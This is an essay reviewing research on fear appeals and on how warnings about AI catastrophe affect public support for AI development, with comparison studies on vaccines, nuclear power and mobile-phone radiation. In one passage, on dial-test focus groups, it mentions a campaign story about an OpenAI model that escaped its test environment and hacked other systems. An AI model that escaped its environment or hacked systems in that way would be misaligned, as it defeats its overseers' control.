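In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which high-school students heard one of three lectures on tooth decay. A week later, dental habits had improved among a net 36% of the students who heard the mildest lecture, but only 8% of those who heard the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. People stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or avoided the subject by forgetting the message or denying that the threat was important.

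Other researchers found that more frightening messages worked better. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain both results with the extended parallel process model. In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. A listener who thinks the threat is trivial ignores the message. One who takes the threat seriously becomes afraid, then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

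Listeners try to control the danger by following the speaker's advice if they are confident that it works and that they can carry it out. Those who doubt either point try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the speaker. The more frightened these listeners are, the more firmly they can be expected to reject the message.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) describes an HIV experiment in which Smerecnik and Ruiter told some people that condoms prevent infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. Frightening content strengthened people's intentions to protect themselves when the text was encouraging about condoms, but slightly weakened those intentions when it was discouraging. Each comparison involved only 30 people, so the slight weakening could easily have been chance.

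Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. They measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29, so a typical person who received one was closer to the recommended attitude or behaviour than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one.

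These results support only part of Witte's model. Messages with efficacy statements had larger effects, but frightening messages without them still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between the strongest messages and moderate ones, the extra fear made no detectable difference.

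Bigsby and Albarracín then examined the two kinds of efficacy separately, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had larger effects when they assured people that the recommended action works (response efficacy). Assuring people that they could carry it out (self-efficacy) had no detectable added effect, contrary to Witte's model. The best evidence comes from 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. Adding this information increased intentions or behaviour by a *d* of 0.79, with little difference between messages that covered only response efficacy and those that covered both kinds. But only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy on its own, so researchers can't yet conclude that it is unimportant.

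Other researchers are much more sceptical about fear appeals. Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked only at behaviour and found an average effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero. Kok and colleagues later argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and at least seven published comments followed, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as success, because it is easier to change people's intentions than their behaviour. Of the 54 articles in a 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour, and it found no effect.

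About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. For the 11 comparisons on the environment or society, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, had found 0.24 for similar topics. Catastrophic risk from AI is more like these topics than like tooth decay, because a person can't inspect an AI company the way they can brush their own teeth. Self-efficacy might therefore matter more for AI than in the health studies, where the recommended action was often easy.

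For a speech about AI, the model predicts that people who hear of a grave danger and a workable remedy will support the remedy, while people who hear only of the danger may avoid the subject or dismiss the warning as hype. The model makes no prediction about support for innovation unless the remedy is specified. Fear should increase support for a ban if the speaker recommends one and convinces listeners that it would work, or for inspection if the speaker recommends continuing development under inspection.

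### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a speaker has described the diseases that AI could cure and is deciding whether to add that AI might kill millions of people. According to the affect heuristic, the warning will make the cures seem less valuable. According to the research on two-sided messages, it will help the speaker's case if the speaker then answers it, and harm the case otherwise. Witte's model suggests that listeners who see no remedy may push the warning out of their minds, in which case their support for AI would hardly change.

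More than one of these effects could occur at once. A listener might trust the speaker more but value the technology less, and the two changes could cancel out, leaving support the same. A researcher who asked only about support would then conclude that the warning had no effect.

To tell the theories apart, researchers could give everyone the same case for AI and randomly vary what follows it. One group would hear nothing more, and the others would hear a warning, either alone or with one of two additions. The predictions in the table below compare each group's support for AI development with the first group's, except where the table mentions inspections.

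| What follows the case for AI | Affect heuristic | Two-sided messages | Witte's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | Falls | Falls | Changes little, because listeners avoid or deny the danger |
| A warning, and the argument that a less careful rival would build it anyway | Falls | Rises | Changes little, for the same reason |
| A warning, and inspections that would work and that listeners can help to bring about | Falls, perhaps by less | Rises if listeners accept inspections as an answer | Support for inspections rises |

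The argument about the rival provides the clearest test because each theory predicts a different result. This argument answers the objection to continuing but gives listeners no way to reduce the danger. A promise of effective inspections would both answer the objection and offer a way to reduce the danger, so if support rose, nobody could tell which had caused the rise.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people, divided into four groups. A correlation of 0.10 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, and researchers need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would need more people to also detect small differences between the three warnings.

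Besides support, they would also have to ask listeners to rate the benefits, to test the affect heuristic, and the speaker's honesty, to test the discounting hypothesis. Witte's model is harder to test, because a listener who has calmly concluded that the danger is small gives the same answer as one who is too frightened to think about it. Researchers could tell them apart by measuring fear immediately after the warning and then checking whether the most frightened listeners went on to deny the danger. Few have collected the data to do this. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis included any measure of fear.

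## Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers who test warnings about AI usually ask people how worried they are or whether they want regulation. Only a few have asked whether people still want the technology, and a rise in worry doesn't show that they want it less.

### Support for developing AI

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two one-sentence messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Both messages began with "Some say". The "social progress" message was that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", and the "Pandora's box" message was that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Everyone read a definition of AI, and the researchers randomly assigned each person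 to also read one of the messages, both or neither.

People then rated how strongly they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged the three ratings into a score from 0 to 4.

| What people read besides the definition | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 469 | 2.50 |
| The progress sentence | 504 | 2.59 |
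| The "end of humanity" sentence | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both sentences, in random order | 473 | 2.55 |

The only statistically significant difference was between people who read only the praise and people who read only the warning, and it was small (*d* = 0.17). Neither sentence had a detectable effect compared with reading nothing.

Comparing these four groups gives an estimate of how admitting danger affects a case for AI. People who read both sentences were 0.04 points less supportive than people who read only the praise. The margin of error is about ±0.11 before allowing for weighting, so the warning could have changed support by anywhere from −0.15 to +0.07 points. Either change would be small. Adding the praise to the warning raised support by 0.14 points. That difference would probably be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but it was not significant after the researchers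 corrected for making several.

Together, the two sentences come close to the combined position but don't quite express it. "Some say" could refer to two camps that disagree with each other, and nobody concludes that development should go ahead despite the danger. The sentences were also very short. Because the researchers averaged the answers to three questions, they could have missed an effect if a warning made people more willing to ban AI but no less willing to fund research.

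Some people also saw pictures of Siri and Alexa, of friendly robots, or of killer machines from films. The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film villains Skynet and Ultron with the "end of humanity" sentence to 2.70 among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the progress sentence.

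Longer messages had larger effects in a preregistered experiment on American adults in May 2024. Researchers gave 829 people a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 877 people an article of similar length on its risks. Another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, the first described AI tailoring lessons to each pupil, while the second said students might stop learning to write and spend more time with their devices than with teachers.

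The optimistic article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the pessimistic article lowered it by 0.67, or about 11% of the length of the scale. In the 2020 experiment, the "end of humanity" sentence had lowered support by about 2% of the scale, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. The researchers in 2024 reported the same two figures for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

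The pessimistic article also increased readers' support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The optimistic article made readers more favourable to AI but had no detectable effect on their support for regulation, although the researchers had predicted a fall.

The warning also lowered readers' faith that science solves problems without creating new ones by 0.22 points. It raised by 0.31 points their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The optimistic article had no detectable effect on either opinion. These results suggest an AI company dwelling on the dangers of its own product could slightly damage the reputation of science too, though the experiment didn't involve a company or any other named speaker.

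The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so impatient people may have remained in that group alone, and some of the measured effect could come from this difference between the groups rather than from the articles. Nobody read both articles, and the pessimistic one dealt largely with everyday harms such as errors, surveillance and worse schooling, so its effect may not carry over to warnings of mass death.

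*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support*, a 2026 journal article, reports two preregistered experiments that measured support for AI research and found an indirect effect of messages about scientific consensus. The messages led people to think that scientists agreed. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support. The experiments randomised who read the messages, but not who became hopeful, so the later steps are less certain than the first. Hope played a larger part among people who thought scientists could work together effectively.

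### Subsidies, appliances and willingness to use AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, with preregistered hypotheses. In the favourable text, participants read that AI might cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies and cleaner power. The critical text was about the electricity that AI consumes, and included the example that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Attributing the information to a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

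Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. These were the average changes compared with a control group that read neither text:

| Question | Favourable text | Critical text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on the environment be good or bad? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should government subsidise heating and cooling systems that use AI? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 | +5.4 |
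| Will AI's effect on humanity be good or bad? | +1.8 | −10.5 |

Both texts changed beliefs about the environment much more than opinions on policy. The effects on support for regulation are uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests for their main predictions, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. The 5.4-point rise in support for regulation would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. The fall in support for subsidies was significant only when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics, such as earlier use of AI.

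The texts' effects on willingness to use AI depended on the product. People who read the critical text said they were 9.3 points less likely to use AI chatbots in future, but were no less interested in a thermostat with AI. The favourable text made the thermostat 11.2 points more attractive and didn't affect expected use of chatbots. The texts' topics could plausibly explain part of this difference, since the favourable text was about buildings and the critical one mentioned ChatGPT by name. They can't explain all of it, because the favourable text also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

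The last row of the table is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. After reading about electricity, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. The affect heuristic predicts this, but reading that AI could worsen climate change also gives people a good reason to think AI is worse for humanity.

Warnings about jobs may reduce willingness to use AI more sharply. In a preregistered experiment, researchers showed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain a video about AI's effect on productivity, its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated topic. Managers who saw the video about replacing workers became less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work (*d* between 0.4 and 0.5). The productivity video had no detectable average effect, so the warning had a larger effect than the positive message, as with the news articles of 2024.

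### Extinction and everyday worries

Some critics of AI companies think that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people during 2024. All participants lived in the United States, except for half of the 3,000 people in the second experiment, who lived in Britain. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that were only about existential risks, only about present harms or only about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

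The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Evidence on the other worries was mixed:

- In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.
- In the second, people thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for multiple tests, this fell just short of significance.
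- In the third, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. The second experiment's result would have supported the critics, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third experiment's margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so any distraction from extinction headlines is probably slight.

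People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential disaster, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That conclusion is about worry. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether people wanted AI development to continue, but they did ask how likely AI was to bring various benefits. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether the extinction headlines made the benefits seem less likely, as the affect heuristic predicts.

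In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a much longer warning. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a text could change opinions at all in one sitting, they also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles, which included the claim that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". They analysed answers from 97 Americans who read this packet between January and May 2026.

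After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there was an effect than if there was none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the change in opinions of AI's effect on society and about 37 for the change in confidence in testing. Bayes factors don't measure how large the changes were. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people's views about humans losing control of AI had changed, which is surprising after a packet about catastrophe.

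The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after people read the packet, in the same order for everyone, so part of the change could come from the questions. They worded the question about society the same way both times, but their analysis compared answers from before and after the reading without using a control group. They didn't ask whether AI development should continue.

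### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that AI was advancing rapidly and could become catastrophic if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version began with fear and moved to hope. The fourth group read no article.

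People who read the fear article rated the risk highest, followed by those who read the mixed article and then the hope article. Of those who read the fear article, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But people found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

The student also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for this. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were too small to distinguish from chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it, which fits the research on efficacy in fear appeals.

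Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern, rising most among people who read the fear article. People were more likely to support a pause if they felt more fear and less likely if they felt more hope.

The results suggest that describing workable safeguards along with the danger can increase support for regulation about as much as describing the danger alone, while increasing support for a pause less. That might encourage a speaker who holds the combined position. But the study randomly assigned only which article people read, not how frightened or hopeful they felt, so the links between feelings and opinions are correlations. It also used just one article of each kind, so other differences between the articles could have affected the results. The student later warned readers that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

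The mixed article is the closest of these messages to a warning with conditions attached, because it presented grave danger along with ways to manage it. However, its hopeful part was about making AI safer, not about what AI might achieve, and it didn't argue for continuing development. The student also didn't measure support for development directly, and answers about regulation or a pause are no substitute for that measure.

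### Which warnings people say would make them act

People who work on campaigns about AI have tested which warnings the public finds most compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which were most and least likely to make the person take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

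Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that a warning of extinction has no effect. A message could persuade many people to sign a petition and still come last if the other messages persuaded more. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, and no one had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom thought of political action as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This makes it doubtful that the winning theme would bring people to a protest.

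The result is also about extinction, not catastrophic risk in general. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk too, and messages about them did better than those about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Wording could account for some of the difference. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could pull down the average for any theme, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

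Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty relating to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to warnings about AI. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, in the hope that the resulting laws will also guard against catastrophe. Independent audits, for instance, could serve both purposes. But they accept that such a campaign might achieve only limited measures, such as parental controls for chatbots.

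Extinction may be a poor topic to open a campaign with, but it may still have a place later. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, with separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. Engagious concluded that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. The story starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to catastrophic dangers in the future.

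Trippenbach and colleagues tested the themes against each other, whereas Engagious presented them in sequence, so the two results don't conflict. The focus groups are weaker evidence, because people who chose to attend a paid discussion aren't a random sample and no participants heard the same story without the catastrophe. Neither test measured support for developing AI. The story Engagious recommends is compatible with the combined position, because a guardrail suggests that development continues, but an opponent of AI could also approve of it.

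### Before and after a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's opinions changed at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

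About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher estimate and six a lower one. People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show a trend.

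This was a before-and-after survey with no control group. Nobody was randomly assigned to hear Soares, and people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unlikely to resemble the public. Although the survey was anonymous, they may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Soares, one of the study's two authors, was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

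The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The wording came from a 2023 public statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed while continuing to build AI, so agreeing with it is weak evidence that a person wants development to stop. Kestin and Soares didn't ask people whether they wanted it to stop.

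Counterarguments may have a different effect when nobody answers them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace, 2024) describes a "casual little survey" in which Americans read arguments that AI is dangerous. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. At Harvard, estimates rose despite the counterarguments, but Soares was there to reply. The contrast fits the research on two-sided messages, but it is only suggestive because the audiences and methods were so different.

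### The message that nobody has tested

Few of these studies can be compared directly, because the researchers described different dangers and asked about different things.

| Study | People | Danger | Support for the technology | Worry or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936, US | End of humanity, in one sentence | No detectable change | No separate measure |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | About 3,000, US | Mostly everyday harms | Fell by 0.67 points out of 7 | More support for regulation |
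| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142, US | Electricity use | Slightly less support for subsidies | Slightly more support for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, US and Britain | Existential risk | No result reported | More worry about existential risk |
| Fear, hope and mixed articles | 1,200, US | Catastrophic risk | No direct measure | More support for regulation after all three |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063, US | Six themes | No measure | Existential risk least likely to prompt action |
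| Hou and colleagues | 97, US | Catastrophic risk | No measure | Worse opinion of AI's effect on society |
| Kestin and Soares | 89, US | Existential risk | No measure | Estimated risk rose by 6 percentage points |

Only Bingaman and colleagues both warned participants of a catastrophe and reported how much they supported developing the technology. The much larger fall in support in 2024 followed an article about schools, jobs and surveillance. Everyday harms may put people off AI more than extinction does, but the larger fall could also be due to the article's length, about 400 words, or its timing, after millions of people had started using chatbots. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar people two articles of equal length, one about everyday harms and one about extinction.

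No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a message in which a speaker warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and argues for continuing to develop it. In related work, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, compared risk and progress frames in two preregistered experiments in Germany, the first with 862 people. But they studied how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, and someone who distrusts a chatbot's explanation of physics could still support developing better chatbots.

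The existing experiments don't show how people would respond to someone who warns about AI's dangers and still supports developing it. Most gave warnings and praise to separate groups. Bingaman and colleagues combined the two, but no speaker explained why the danger wasn't a reason to stop. The Oxford student's mixed article described safeguards but no benefits.

Researchers at Cornell have registered an experiment called *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which received ethics approval in June 2026. They plan to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.25. Bingaman and colleagues found a gap of only 0.17 between praise and warning, so the experiment could easily miss an effect that small.

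## Experiments on vaccines, mobile phones and nanotechnology

Admitting that a technology is dangerous can separately affect how much people trust the speaker and how willing they are to accept the technology. A car dealer who tells a buyer that the gearbox is worn gives them a reason to trust the dealer but also a reason not to buy the car. Few experiments on AI have measured both reactions. Researchers have measured them together more often for vaccines and nuclear power, usually with messages from a public authority.

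### Disclosing a vaccine's faults

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments on representative samples totaling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read about a hypothetical vaccine. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, some texts offered vague reassurance, such as that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects, while others openly described good or bad features, for instance that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine.

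People who read about the vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

People who learned that the vaccine was worse than a flu vaccine had a good reason to want it less, so openness alone does not explain the fall in acceptance. In his talk *Transparency Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Reduce Skepticism*, Petersen (2021) reported little evidence from an experiment with more than 6,800 people that openness reduced scepticism unless the vaccine was very safe and effective. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, he calls the hesitancy that follows disclosure "reason-based", meaning that authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking.

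Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote persuasive messages from British official sources as balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits, stated how uncertain the evidence was and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read either the persuasive or the balanced version of a message about COVID-19 vaccines. In a separate experiment, 1,034 adults read one of the two versions of a message about building a nuclear power plant.

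People who read the balanced nuclear message gave its writers higher trust ratings than people who read the persuasive one (4.63 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but they supported the new plant less. For vaccines, the two types of message produced no detectable difference in trust or willingness to be vaccinated. Neither experiment had a group that read nothing, so either the balanced nuclear message may have lowered support or the persuasive one may have raised it.

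People's earlier opinions explain part of the difference between the two topics. In both experiments, people who were initially sceptical trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, while people who were initially favourable trusted the two about equally. Most of the vaccine sample was already favourable, so the sceptics had little effect on its average. About 14% of that sample had such positive views that they were likely to trust the persuasive message slightly more.

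The balanced messages did not urge readers to accept the technology. Kerr and colleagues note that a writer could disclose all the same information and still recommend one choice, and they leave that kind of message to future research. Such a message would be much closer to the combined position than any they tested.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page said there was no link, which is what the research shows. The new one says that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link, and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting one. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by Robert Böhm and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing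 to get them and trusted the CDC less, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

Trust probably moved in opposite directions in the two vaccine studies because the texts contained different kinds of admission. Petersen and colleagues' texts disclosed real faults in the hypothetical vaccine. The CDC's new page casts doubt on a well-established finding and accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence, so a reader who believes it should trust those authorities less. The experiment using the CDC page can't separate the effect of the accusation from that of the uncertainty.

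Böhm and colleagues accept admitting uncertainty as long as authorities keep it in proportion to the evidence, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). Böhm also wants a clear recommendation for action to accompany it, according to LISAvienna, a life-science network in Vienna. A speaker on AI can easily give a clear recommendation, but keeping a warning in proportion is harder because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

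### Whether trust leads to acceptance later

Petersen argues that openness helps in the long run, because people who trust the authorities will listen to them in the next health crisis. This is a prediction, since his experiments did not follow people into another crisis. It assumes that trust makes people more willing to act, which recent evidence gives some reason to doubt. People who trust science tend to be more willing to protect themselves against disease, but in the experiments reported in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, raising people's trust in science did not strengthen their intentions to do so.

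Studies of how people react to bad news provide better evidence for a delayed benefit. In December 2020 Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of how safe or how effective a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine was. Some people saw only a single figure, and others also saw a range around it. Seeing the range did not reduce people's belief in the figure or their willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then learned that newer results were worse than the estimate, though still within the range. Those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who had not.

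*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result in 328 British adults. A government representative spoke about vaccine effectiveness with certainty to one group and with uncertainty to the other, and both groups then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated (*d* = 0.34 for willingness) fell more in the group that had heard certainty.

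A company that has warned of AI accidents might therefore keep more public confidence after one than a company that promised safety. This could apply to a damaging cyberattack or a failed product, but not to a disaster that kills everyone, and perhaps not to one so large that people no longer care who predicted it.

### Numbers, vague words and disagreement

The wording of an admission matters too. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The text contained an estimate alone, an estimate with a numerical range, or an estimate with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust:

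| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust. The verbal warning greatly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with the unemployment figure, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number, but not in the writers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later ran an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people and found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

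These averages may hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which an official gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, such as the number of people out of work, for which statisticians can calculate a range from the data. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so their results don't show that "a 10% chance of catastrophe" is a safer phrase for a speaker to use than "some chance of catastrophe". Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that numerical ranges reassure people partly because they imply that the speaker has some control over the uncertainty.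 A precise figure for AI could give the same impression without justification.

The source of the uncertainty may matter more than its format. Stedtnitz and colleagues report that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, and often don't mind when it comes from limited data. Warnings about AI involve both limited data and very public disagreement among experts.

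### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

People who hold the combined position usually call for safeguards, and they may expect these to reassure the public. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested that expectation with "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around mobile phones and their masts. Scientists had not shown that these fields were harmful, but governments were considering precautions in case they were.

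In October 2003, 246 people, recruited from the students and staff of the University of Innsbruck, read a short text. It mentioned a debate about the risks and then said that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. About a quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others also read about one of three precautions:

- The commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible.
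- Many local communities wanted no masts near schools, day care centres or hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened on average, whichever precaution it was, although the increase for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. They probably took the precaution as a sign that officials thought the danger might be real, since governments don't usually protect schools from something harmless.

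Half the participants also read a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether existing protection was sufficient, but this had no detectable effect. The participants seem to have learned more from what the authorities did than from what scientists said, though Wiedemann and Schütz thought the sentence might have been too weak.

In another experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. Those who read about it had less trust that public health was protected. They also felt somewhat more threatened, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured trust in the protection, not in the person describing it. A listener could find a speaker honest and still think that nobody has the danger under control. Wiedemann and Schütz didn't ask whether people still wanted mobile phones or masts.

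Several later studies found that precautions raised concern, but most of them used students or other convenience samples. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tried to reproduce the effect with 1,717 Australians, recruited using quotas for age, sex and region, but couldn't. They also tested two ways of making a precautionary message less alarming.

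One approach was to remove an apparent contradiction. In earlier focus groups, people had noticed that officials called the technology safe and then advised caution, and one participant suspected that "they know more than they're letting on". Boehmert and colleagues therefore explained that the precautions were for people who were worried and wanted to reduce their exposure, not a response to a proven risk, but this explanation made no difference.

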